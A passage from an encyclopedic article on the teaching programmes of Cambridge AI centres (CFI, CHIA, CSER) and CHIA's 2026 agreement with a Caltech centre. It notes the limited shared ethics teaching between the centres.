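CFI had a long head start in teaching, as its part-time MSt was entering its fourth year when ITH opened. Peters said the MSt students included people from big technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service, as well as artists and journalists. CHIA's *Launch of our new courses* (2024) announced the centre's two degrees on 29 August 2024, and the first students arrived from more than 16 countries in October 2025. CSER's MPhil also took its first students that month. CHIA's second group started in October 2026.

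The University of Cambridge asks applicants for CHIA's PhD to explain how they have prepared for its computational, mathematical and programming components. The MPhil is open to people with less preparation, but those who need technical skills must take two modules in them. All MPhil students take an eight-hour introduction to human-inspired AI and four optional modules, then write a dissertation of up to 15,000 words, which counts for half the marks. The full-time course lasts nine months.

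Korhonen said in 2023, when talking about education, that working within the institute would let CHIA combine its understanding of algorithms with "the expertise in ethics from the other centres". The published courses give little sign that this has happened. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching* page for the MPhil does not mention any teaching by CFI or CSER, though somebody from CFI may have taught an option, since the options change each year with the interests of the staff. CHIA has its own teaching staff, and its own optional modules cover areas including responsible AI, according to CHIA's *MPhil in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*.

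PhD students also attend CHIA's seminars and may take modules from its MPhil. According to the University of Cambridge's *Teaching* page for the PhD, those doing interdisciplinary research may sit in on methods classes in other departments, with permission. The most definite link with CFI's staff is that Weller is listed as a possible co-supervisor. CFI offers its own MPhil students lectures and reading groups across the institute, so students from the two centres can probably meet informally. These arrangements fall some way short of the shared education Korhonen described, in which people learning to build AI would also learn from the institute's ethics specialists.

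### The agreement with Caltech

On 5 November 2026, CHIA announced a three-year agreement with a centre at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that connects scientific research with public policy. The two centres already worked together through a joint laboratory on climate and social intelligence. CHIA (2026) described plans for student exchanges and possible summer schools and short research visits, but gave no budget. The partners want to understand how AI systems reach decisions and make them work in society's interests. Caltech brings expertise in explainable AI and AI alignment.

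The agreement also moves CHIA further into the social questions that the launch announcement assigned to the other centres. Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher who co-directs the Caltech centre, hopes to compare how Europe and the United States regulate AI, what people in each place think of it, and how it affects their economies and jobs. CFI, which is in the same institute as CHIA, offers a PhD covering many of these subjects, but CHIA did not mention CFI or CSER when it announced the agreement.
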